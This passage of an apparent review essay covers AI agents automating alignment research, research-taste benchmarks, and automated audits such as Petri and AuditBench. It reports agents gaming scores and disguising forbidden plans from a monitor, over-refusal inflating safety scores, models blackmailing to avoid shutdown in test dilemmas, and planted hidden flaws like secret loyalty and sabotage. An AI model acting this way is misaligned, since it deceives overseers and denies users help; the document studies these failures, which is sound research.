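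Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the non-experts could provide the labels, and the experts' answers would show how much of the gap the student had recovered. This would replace the small model's mistakes with human ones, but it still couldn't test a model on questions too hard for the experts.

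## The experiment on ten known alignment failures

Many alignment problems already have public benchmarks that distinguish good behavior from bad, so agents can score their work without answers from experts. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that research agents had used such benchmarks to reduce ten common failures in small models. The later version's title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that people already know how to measure, which fits the results better.

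### Five agents and a shared leaderboard

Each failure had its own small open model, with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights, and its own team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Four other agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey, with a recipe for each method they found. The five then worked in parallel, each repeating the same steps:

1. The agent reads the survey and the team's results so far, picks a method, and describes it in a short paper.
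2. Two AI monitors read the code. One rejects any method that uses benchmark data or text written by a stronger model, and the other rejects code that doesn't match the paper.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program scores the trained model.
5. The agent posts its score and code to a forum that the whole team can read.

Each team had up to 48 hours, and most tested 150 to 220 methods. Each agent described its method before it saw a score, so it couldn't make up a reason for the result afterwards. It also submitted a whole trained model, so it couldn't use the trick from the weak-to-strong experiment of changing one answer at a time to find out which were right.

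### How the score works

The agents try to improve three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, they get credit for the share of the remaining gap that they close:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

where 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of its gap. PGR has the same form, but its ceiling is a model trained on the right answers.

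The overall score is the geometric mean of these gaps, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.29, while an ordinary average would give 0.37. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero, so an agent can't do well by fixing the easy benchmarks and ignoring the hard one.

| Failure | What the model does | Agents' best method | Best human idea |
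|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it has the information to recognize as false | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | 0% |
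| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% | none proposed |
| Power seeking | Does harm to gain needless advantages | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | none proposed |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% | none proposed |
| Sycophancy | Caves to a user's stated belief | 26% | 12% |

(The human figures ignore a check on the model's general abilities, which some of the ideas failed.)

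A method with a low overall score can still make a large improvement on one benchmark. The best method for sycophancy scored 26% overall, but it closed 68% of the gap on a benchmark about giving feedback and 33% on one about personal conflicts. The overall score implies that it closed only about 8% on the third, which tests whether the model changes its answers to suit the user.

In the best method for reducing deception, the agent trained the model on pairs of passages to continue. The passages in each pair were identical except that one contained a true statement (the capital of Australia is Canberra) and the other a false one (it is Sydney). The model had to correct the false statement and carry on from the true one. Since nothing else differed, it could only get both right by responding to whether the statement was true. This avoids the problem in the made-up flattery study, where a chatbot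 could score well by contradicting everybody.

### How far the fixes carried over

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved performance on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The agents' methods still produced gains when Chen and colleagues applied them to models up to 4.7 times larger, although the largest had only 14 billion weights.

They also ran Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke another into misbehaving and grades the worst thing it does. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, but by very different amounts. On a scale from 1 (safe) to 10, the best method for prompt injection lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the possible improvement. The best method for deception lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28%. The benchmarks did not show this difference, because the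 two methods had closed about the same share of the gap on them, 79% and 82%.

For deception and prompt injection, the audit also covered weaker methods from the leaderboard. A middling method for deception did as well as the winner (5.4 against 5.7, within the margin of error), and one near the bottom made the model worse than no training did. For prompt injection, a middling method improved the model by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. The later part of the search may therefore have raised the benchmark scores without making the models much safer. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because the audit tested only four methods per failure.

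Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered a lot. When a team working on prompt injection had only one benchmark to improve, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−12%). But it closed 69% of the gap on the held-out benchmark, so testing on that benchmark alone would have made a narrow fix look general.

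A larger trial on jailbreaks had a similar result. Each of three teams improved its results on its own benchmark, but on average their best methods had almost no effect on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen.

### Thirty human ideas, one try each

For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

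The contest was far from equal, because the researchers wrote down a method and never saw how it scored. The best human idea for deception described its settings as "starting values to tune", but its author had no chance to tune them. The idea used the same basic mechanism as the agents' winning method, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

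The scoring rule makes a single try especially risky. An idea that greatly improves three benchmarks and slightly worsens a fourth gets zero. An agent can see which benchmark got worse and revise the idea in the next round, but the researchers couldn't. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 tries, so it includes some luck. If chance gives each method's score a standard deviation of about three points, the best of 150 equally good methods will look about eight points better than it is. That could explain a good part of the agents' lead on sycophancy, but not their lead on jailbreaks or prompt injection.

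The agents needed 9.7 hours to beat the best human idea on deception and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks, and they probably tried dozens of methods in that time. So on these two failures, the best human idea was better than most of the agents' early ones. The agents had the advantage of being able to try many methods and learn from the scores. A fairer test would give researchers the same scoring program and several days to use it.

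Anthropic's announcement made the difference look larger by giving 85% for the agents on deception and 20% for people. These figures seem to compare the average of the agents' best methods with the average of all the human ideas. Chen and colleagues call the human ideas "one-shot" in the abstract of the paper's later version, and in both versions they caution against treating this as a direct comparison between agents and people.

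The cost difference is easier to defend. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 plus the GPUs, while one idea from a researcher could cost $1,200. A company that already has good benchmarks for a failure can afford to let agents search, even if its own researchers have better ideas.

### Whether agents need a starting direction

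Chen and colleagues also gave the human ideas to the agents. In 30 new runs, the agents started from one researcher's idea, tested it faithfully, and then improved it or moved on. In another 30 runs, they chose their own starting point. The two sets of runs did about equally well.

The result was the same when each of five agents working on jailbreaks started from a different human idea. These teams explored a wider range of methods at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, nearly all the teams' methods belonged to one or two families.

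Wen and colleagues had found the opposite in the weak-to-strong experiment, where agents with different assigned directions made faster progress. The newer result rests on more runs, since the earlier comparison had only one team per condition. But the two experiments also differed in ways that could explain the results:

- For known failures, the literature already contains good starting points, and every team read the same survey of it. Weak-to-strong supervision had fewer methods to borrow, and they had worked poorly.
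- The earlier directions were a vague sentence or so, while these were complete methods. Detailed guidance had made the earlier agents do worse.
- The agents in the newer experiment ran on a later model.

The first explanation is probably the most important. Clark had written that the real question was when machines could effectively propose their own research directions. For known failures, machines can now do this well enough that a researcher's idea adds no measurable benefit, but they draw on directions that people have published. For example, 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy built on a 2023 paper by having the model learn from its own non-flattering answers.

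Chen and colleagues pushed the agents toward less obvious ideas by having another model reject unsurprising proposals. For power seeking, the resulting method matched the usual benchmark score and did much better on the audit. For sycophancy, it raised the benchmark score from 23% to 34% but did worse on the audit, hardly better than the untrained model. So novelty can help, but you couldn't tell from the benchmark score when it had.

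### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In all of this work, a strong model was fixing weak ones. A company that wants AI to help align its successors needs a weaker model to fix a stronger one, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The early version had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models.

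Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 datasets. Training on the best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data.

This is the most striking result in the paper, but the comparison favors Sonnet 5. It was trying to raise its score on that audit and kept the best of 50 attempts, whereas Anthropic's full training has to prepare a model for far more than these ten failures. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvement would last through the long reinforcement learning that makes models more capable. And Sonnet 5 is only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with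 a successor far more capable than the agent training it.

Even so, training a large production model on a few thousand examples from an agent produced most of the desired improvement on these tests. If a new audit that wasn't designed around those ten failures gave similar results, agents could plausibly take over much of routine alignment training.

### Side effects and lucky re-runs

Every method had to pass a check on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Anthropic announced that the agents' fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that the best methods preserved general capability, but changed this to "largely preserves" in the later version.

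The more cautious wording is right. The models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, and in five of them the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. These drops passed the check because it used only 200 test prompts, too few to distinguish a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points from chance. Any one of the drops could be due to chance, but if the training had no effect on following instructions, the probability of ten drops in ten cases would be about one in a thousand.

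Models can also become safer by refusing more. In a separate run, twelve agents spent a week trying to fix all the failures of a 32-billion-parameter model at once, with their methods scored by a Petri audit. The best accepted method scored 22 out of 100. A rejected method scored 48 and did better on nine of the ten kinds of failure, but it made the model turn down harmless requests. Over-refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. The agents would have produced a much less helpful model if people hadn't foreseen the problem and added a test for it.

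Cheating was less of a problem than in the weak-to-strong experiment. An AI monitor read the full record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning, and Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, agents made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some methods involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked.

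The true rate may be higher, because the 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught. The agents often wrote down what they were doing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more determined to get a high score might try harder.

### Fixing the test or fixing the model

Training a model on a failure can stop the failure from appearing in the test without fixing the underlying problem. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found this in *Teaching Claude Why*, when they tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

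Claude Sonnet 4 was first trained on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. Its misbehavior on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger set of these brought it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehavior on separate, broader audits.

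A different dataset worked better. It contains conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, so the user, rather than the assistant, is tempted to break the rules. Training on it improved results on the original test just as much with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit.

An agent trying only to improve its score on the dilemma test would have had little reason to prefer the advice conversations. Kutasov and colleagues preferred them partly because the conversations were so unlike the test, which made the improvement more likely to carry over to other situations. Adding the broader audit to the agent's score would help it choose, but the researchers would then need another audit to check the result. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training on cases like the test removes little misalignment and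 makes the rest harder to detect.

This is compatible with the ten-failure experiment, where fixes did carry over to new tests, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose held-out benchmarks that test for the same mechanism in a new setting. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, for instance, and don't expect a fix for one to help with the other. Their Petri audits of the small models were similarly targeted. Their agents showed that a fix can work on new examples of the same failure, while Kutasov and colleagues looked for effects on other kinds of misbehavior.

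The effect of alignment training also depends on a model's earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can go through identical alignment training and come out with different values, depending on which description of their intended behavior they had learned from beforehand. A fix that works on one model may therefore teach different values to another.

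### Failures that have no benchmark

Agents have nothing to improve if nobody has built a benchmark. Chen and colleagues expect benchmarks to be missing when a failure is new, or when it was too minor in earlier models to seem worth measuring. Someone then has to notice the failure, decide what counts as an instance, and build several tests that measure it in different ways. People had done nearly all of this for the ten known failures before the agents started.

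AI could help with some of these steps. Chen and colleagues suggest a system that turns a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test, which would save time once somebody has seen the failure. They also suggest training a model to predict the next generation of AI's failures from those of earlier generations. That could give an earlier warning, but the model would learn only from failures people had already found.

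Fixes for rare failures are hard to test, even when the failures are known. The benchmarks in this experiment had about 200 test examples on average, and Chen and colleagues used only models that failed often enough to leave room for improvement. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, a 200-conversation test has a 2% chance of catching it. A method that cures the problem would nearly always get the same score as one that does nothing. Better ways to estimate rare risks would help, and Chen and colleagues list them as another research topic.

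Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked on something for days. The teams could try 150 methods because each took half an hour to train and about as long to score. If scoring a method took two days, five agents could test only five methods in the same 48 hours. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training models to predict which methods will work, so that agents can run long experiments only on the most promising ones.

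## Tests of research judgment

Agents working on the ten known failures did just as well without a researcher's idea to start from, but people had already chosen the failures and built the benchmarks. Choosing what to work on is part of research judgment, which is often called research taste. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025), an early attempt to measure research taste, distinguishes choosing a problem, such as studying flattery rather than deception, from choosing how to work on it, such as which training data to try next.

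Two tests from 2026 with similar names had opposite results. In TasteVal, the best model chose experiments more efficiently than experts. In TASTE, models had to predict which of two safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model did worse at this than other researchers, and most models did about as well as chance.

### Choosing experiments for a score

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* separates choosing an experiment from coding it. The model or person being tested describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the result. These steps repeat until the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Nobody tells the coding agent whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

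The eight tasks include preparing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. They are secret so that models can't learn the answers in training, but Jaffe and Sherburn published an unused example. In it, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and selects 500 million to train a small model. The score depends on how well that model predicts clean text, and every language counts equally. The raw text includes only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the researcher must decide how often to repeat them.

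To compare two runs, Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of the two final scores and look at how much chip time each run needed to reach it. Suppose an expert finishes with 60 points after 40 hours, while a model passes 60 points after 16 hours and finishes with 63. The model is 40/16 = 2.5 times as efficient. If the model had instead finished with 50 points after 40 hours, and the expert had passed 50 after 10 hours, the model would be 10/40 = 0.25 times as efficient.

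They take the geometric mean of these ratios, first over a model's runs on each task and then over the tasks, so a 4 and a 0.25 average out to 1. They compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and multiply the result by Opus 5.0's ratio to the experts, because comparing a model directly with the experts would give it no credit for going beyond the expert's final score.

Claude Opus 5.5 came out 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied enormously between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight. The comparison favored the 24 experts in one way. About three of them attempted each task and only the best attempt counted, while the model's figure averages its good and bad runs. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, including salary, and a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282.

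The ratio can make a small lead look big, though, because progress usually slows toward the end of a run. If the expert's last 24 hours added only one point, a model that is barely better will look 2.5 times as efficient. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

Experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This fits Epoch AI's finding that models struggle to pick out the key results.

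Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare the experts' submissions and 540 of the models' final submissions with the literature. It found no truly new component in any of them. Most of both groups' best work combined or adapted known methods, so the test doesn't show whether people are more inventive than models.

### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgment about whole projects. The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship program. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and the team wrote others. Opus 4.6 then wrote 135 new proposals to answer 45 of these questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a scheming model might try but that the designers of a safety test never thought of.

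Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged each set of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. They had 150 minutes for every 15 proposals, or about ten minutes per proposal.

Before the discussions, when two researchers from different pairs compared the same two proposals, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% for judgments in which a researcher was strongly confident.

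Discussion alone doesn't explain that increase, because agreement between the pairs across all judgments was 49% after the discussions, slightly lower than before. Strongly confident judgments made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. For the rest, one expert's judgment was almost no help in predicting another's.

Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and used no proposal more than ten times. That left 92 pairs. Many combine proposals written for different questions, so often no other researcher had scored both. To estimate human performance, the team compared the first researcher's scores with those other researchers gave without discussing the proposals. The other researchers' scores favored the same proposal 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals,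 the figure was 83%.

Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 77% for the researchers. Baig and colleagues give Fable 5's score a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, and the researchers' score is about as uncertain. Fable 5 could therefore be no better than chance or almost as good as the researchers. The 92 pairs also contain less information than 92 independent pairs would, because the same proposals appear in several pairs.

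Much of Fable 5's shortfall came from the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. It scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, so to average 60% overall it must have been right on only about a quarter of these 18, well below chance. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the question was left out, models did 17 points better on the same-question pairs.

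This looks like a specific fault that training or a better prompt might fix. Before the team limited how often a proposal could appear, researchers agreed with each other about 79% of the time on pairs from different questions. The 10-point gap between that and Fable 5's 69% could be due to chance.

In the comments on *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgments but the models couldn't. The reply was that giving models more time to reason is a fairer equivalent. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning. The proposals were also hard for the models to judge, because Opus 4.6 had already discarded the drafts it considered weaker. The remaining differences were probably ones that models are bad at noticing.

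### Why the same model does well on one test and badly on the other

Claude Opus 5 took both tests, so the opposite results aren't due to one test using better models. It was about as efficient as the best experts on four of the TasteVal tasks, with a ratio of 1.12, but was near chance on TASTE.

In TasteVal, a poor choice of experiment uses up some chip time, but the model soon sees from its score that the choice was poor and can learn from that before choosing again. In TASTE, the model makes one judgment about projects that would take months, and nobody has carried them out to see which is better.

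Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the score matters by hiding it on those four tasks. Opus 5's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts it was compared with had still seen their scores. In almost every run without the score, the model built its own test, often from public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. Losing the score therefore probably explains part of the difference, but choosing a project also seems to be harder for models than choosing an experiment.

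A test in political science found a similar split. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared studies of American politics proposed by 19 models with condensed versions of papers by the political economist Jim Snyder. Doctoral students and AI graders judged them without knowing which was which. Almost all the leading models released in 2026 beat Snyder's papers on study design, but they mostly lost on how much the study would teach us about an important question.

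The students did not consistently agree on which questions were better, so Hall and Myers can't tell whether the models lack a skill or there is no clear standard to meet. Snyder's questions can still win on average even when graders disagree about individual papers. If each grader prefers Snyder's question 70% of the time, independently of the others, two graders will agree on only 58% of the pairs of questions.

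### Predicting what researchers did next

Another way to test judgment is to compare it with what researchers did, or with what other researchers later found useful. For TastyBench, Mahajan and colleagues had models compare 38 papers and rank them, then checked the ranking against how quickly each paper gained citations. The models did poorly, but the team suspects that citations are a bad measure of quality.

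Models can learn to predict citations, however. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that beat leading general models after training on 700,000 matched pairs of papers. So at least part of the general models' problem on that measure was a lack of skill. But a model trained this way may learn what is popular rather than what is important. An alignment team using it might then do more work on already crowded subjects.

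*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models reached 26% of the human level at matching the papers that researchers cited, and 18% at matching the researchers' ideas. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete plans. Plans that didn't match could still be good, since researchers may not have tried them yet.

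*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that models' ideas cover a much narrower range than people's, even when both start from the same earlier papers. A reviewer who sees one idea at a time would miss this. The narrow range would matter most to a lab that relied on thousands of copies of one model to decide what to study.

In alignment, *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* (Roytburg and Shi, 2026) looked at the supporting experiments that follow a safety paper's main finding. In the flattery study, a good follow-up would check whether the chatbot also disagrees with users who are right. A model that could reliably propose such checks would be useful even if people still chose the topic.

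This study is weak evidence either way. A commenter pointed out that it treated a December 2025 paper as memorized by Claude Haiku 4.5, although Anthropic had released that model in October. The commenter doubted that any of the models had memorized the papers, and worried more about the small number of papers and whether better prompts would have improved the models' results. A model can also propose a good experiment that the original researchers didn't run.

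Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test using 129 moments from real research sessions, chosen because a researcher working with Claude had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Anthropic showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's step better 51% of the time and the later Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

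The judge knew that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's step, which might have led to a worse detour. Anthropic also acknowledges that the comparison isn't like-for-like, because it deliberately chose moments when people had done badly. According to a wiki summary, *Anthropic recursive self improvement*, models won only about 20% of the time at 127 other moments when the researcher's step had been strong.

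If that 20% applies to Mythos Preview, researchers would have to go wrong at over two thirds of all such moments for its suggestion to be better than theirs more than half the time. The model could still be very useful as a second opinion when a researcher is stuck. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because every model was tested on the same moments.

### A lack of skill or no right answer

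When a model disagrees with experts, it may have poor judgment, or the experts' answer may be no better than its own. Simple arithmetic shows how much this affects a score like TASTE's.

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *q*. Two researchers then agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

Agreement of 77% implies that about 87% of the labels are correct, so a model that always picked the better proposal would score only about 87%. At the original 53% agreement, the same model would score only 62%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Selecting the pairs on which researchers agreed made it possible to detect skill.

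But the same 77% agreement could arise if neither proposal were better and 87% of researchers preferred one of them because it was fashionable. The model would then lose points for not following the fashion. Agreement between researchers can't distinguish these two cases.

The recorded discussions give some idea of how often a right answer might exist. Baig and colleagues sorted the researchers' disagreements by cause:

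| Cause | Share | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| One didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% | A literature search |
| They expected different results, such as how well a technique would generalize | 23% | An experiment |
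| They weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently | 21% | Possibly nothing |
| Other | 19% | Unclear |

More than a third of the disagreements came from misunderstandings or missing information, and another 23% were about factual questions that an experiment might answer. So many of these pairs probably have a better answer, even when researchers disagree. Disagreements about priorities are harder to settle, although some may also rest on factual beliefs, such as how likely future models are to scheme.

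Some evidence also points to a real lack of skill. *SoundnessBench* (2026) has models judge whether the methods in 1,099 machine-learning proposals are sound, which is a narrower question than whether the research is worth doing. The models were too optimistic compared with reviewers' scores. On TASTE, models changed their stated preferences by as much as 25 percentage points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order, which no view about what makes research important would justify.

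The best way to distinguish poor judgment from a missing answer would be to carry out the projects. Each fellowship proposal behind TASTE was meant for one or two people over four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. Carrying out 20 of them could cost $1.2 million in computing and take 80 to 160 months of researchers' time. Using fellowship projects that are already finished would be cheaper. Researchers and models without access to the results would predict which projects had worked, and a separate group would judge the outcomes without seeing the predictions.

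If researchers predicted the outcomes much better than models did, the models would lack a skill that people have. If researchers agreed with each other but couldn't predict the outcomes, their agreement would mostly reflect shared taste. If nobody could predict the outcomes, a lab would do better to try many small projects than to search for a better judge.

Researchers can already test judgment about single experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their test, given the earlier results from the same run. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. In a similar test for alignment, researchers could ask models to predict whether a fix would carry over to a benchmark the agents had never seen, or lower the score in a later audit. This would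 replace some of the opinions about a proposal with a result that people can measure within days. It wouldn't work for projects about models that don't exist yet, where researchers may have to choose long before anyone can check whether they were right.

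## Automated audits of AI models

AI systems already routinely test other models for bad behavior, which is one kind of alignment work. Anthropic has used Petri, the automated audit that Chen and colleagues used to check their agents' fixes, in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies heavily on Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. OpenAI uses auditing agents to look for misbehavior, alongside fixed tests and monitoring, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

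### How Petri works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. Doing this by hand means inventing a company, writing its emails, building the software the model will use, running the model, and reading everything it wrote. Petri hands most of this to two other models:

1. The researcher writes a short instruction in plain English. It might say to make the target an email assistant, let it find out that the company plans to replace it, and see whether it threatens anyone.
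2. An auditing model turns the instruction into a scenario and plays every part except the target's. When the target opens an inbox, the auditor makes up the emails.
3. The auditor adapts to what the target does. It can rewind the conversation and try another approach, or write the first words of the target's reply.
4. A judging model scores the transcript for things like deception and flattery, and picks out the most worrying transcripts for a person to read.

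Anthropic says that testing an idea this way takes a person only minutes. Its first public trial ran 111 instructions on 14 models.

In that trial, some models tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing. The researchers changed the scenario one feature at a time and found that models did this much less when they had less freedom to act. But some models tried to report a company even when its wrongdoing was putting sugar in candy, so they may have been reacting more to how the scenario was set up than to any harm. The researchers could discover this possibility only because someone thought to make the wrongdoing harmless.

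Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models. If half the instructions give the model being tested a chance to deceive someone, it will score about five times as high for deception as it would if only a tenth did. The score therefore doesn't show how often the model will deceive people in ordinary use.

A companion tool called Bloom generates a set of tests for one behavior that the researcher chooses, and it doesn't need a list of right answers. Anthropic has since connected Bloom to Petri, so a team could notice something odd with Petri and then measure it with Bloom.

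### Planting a flaw and looking for it

To test an audit, researchers need models with flaws they already know about. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted one of 14 behaviors in each of 56 copies of an open model. One copy praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other people normally. Others invented citations or were secretly loyal to a country.

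The team trained each behavior into models in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described the model behaving that way. It also used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its flaw, succeeding if any of them was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, so the overall success rate for each set comes from almost 900 investigations.

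| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the target to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The target's guesses at the user's next message, collected by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Openings for the target's replies, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

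The top three tools are designed to get the target to reveal something it would avoid when answering as an assistant. They made no difference when the agent had to use them without a helper model. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it. The helper model made the tools effective by writing many varied prompts.

Petri's summaries made the agent better at finding some flaws and worse at others. In 41 of 64 runs, the agent correctly identified a model that gave in to users, up from 17 with chat alone. But it found a flaw involving animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. Petri's standard instructions mostly gave models chances to commit serious sabotage, and agents that read the summaries spent less time exploring for themselves.

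The way the team planted a flaw affected detection even more than the choice of tool did. In the two groups of models trained on documents, the best tool found 87% and 83% of flaws. Its overall average of 58% implies that it found only about 31% in models trained on example conversations. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These rates overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit. The agent knew there was a flaw to find, and a program with the answer key checked its ten guesses. Without a key, people would have to follow up all ten, and the agent would also make ten guesses about a model with no flaw. Because every model in the benchmark had a planted flaw, the experiment doesn't measure false alarms. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent would probably make better use of the same tools.

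Human teams have also done this kind of audit. In an earlier study that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting its reward. In another, testers who could only chat with the models couldn't identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. Neither study used the 56 models, so we can't say whether people would have done better than the agent on them.

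Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its prerelease audits could catch a model trained to openly sabotage the company. A model trained to hide its sabotage would be a harder and more important test.

### Agents that look inside a model

Auditing agents can also use interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal numbers into components that often correspond to recognizable subjects, such as government regulation. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's internal numbers in words.

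These tools sometimes help a lot. One of the 56 models expressed skepticism about laws regulating AI only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 tries with chat alone, 8 with the autoencoder, and 14 with the oracle. But it succeeded in 15 when a helper model that had no access to the target's internals wrote raw text for the target to continue.

The results were similar across the benchmark. Tools that read or changed the target's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

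Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often had the evidence but misread it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the tests' expected answers into its code. The autoencoder showed that the model represented the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Another model became more enthusiastic with every message. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents called it flattery. The honesty tool misled the agents by making models admit to faults they didn't have.

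Kosmos had the same weakness in biology, where it described its data more accurately than it interpreted them. But an auditing agent can test an interpretation within seconds by asking the target model another question, so slow experiments can't explain the weakness in audits.

Another approach is to have the model report on itself. In April 2026, Anthropic described "introspection adapters", small additions to a model that train it to report behaviors it learned during fine-tuning. The adapters also worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways. They could make planted flaws much easier to find, but it is less clear how well they would work on flaws that arise during a model's main training.

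### Planted flaws and natural ones

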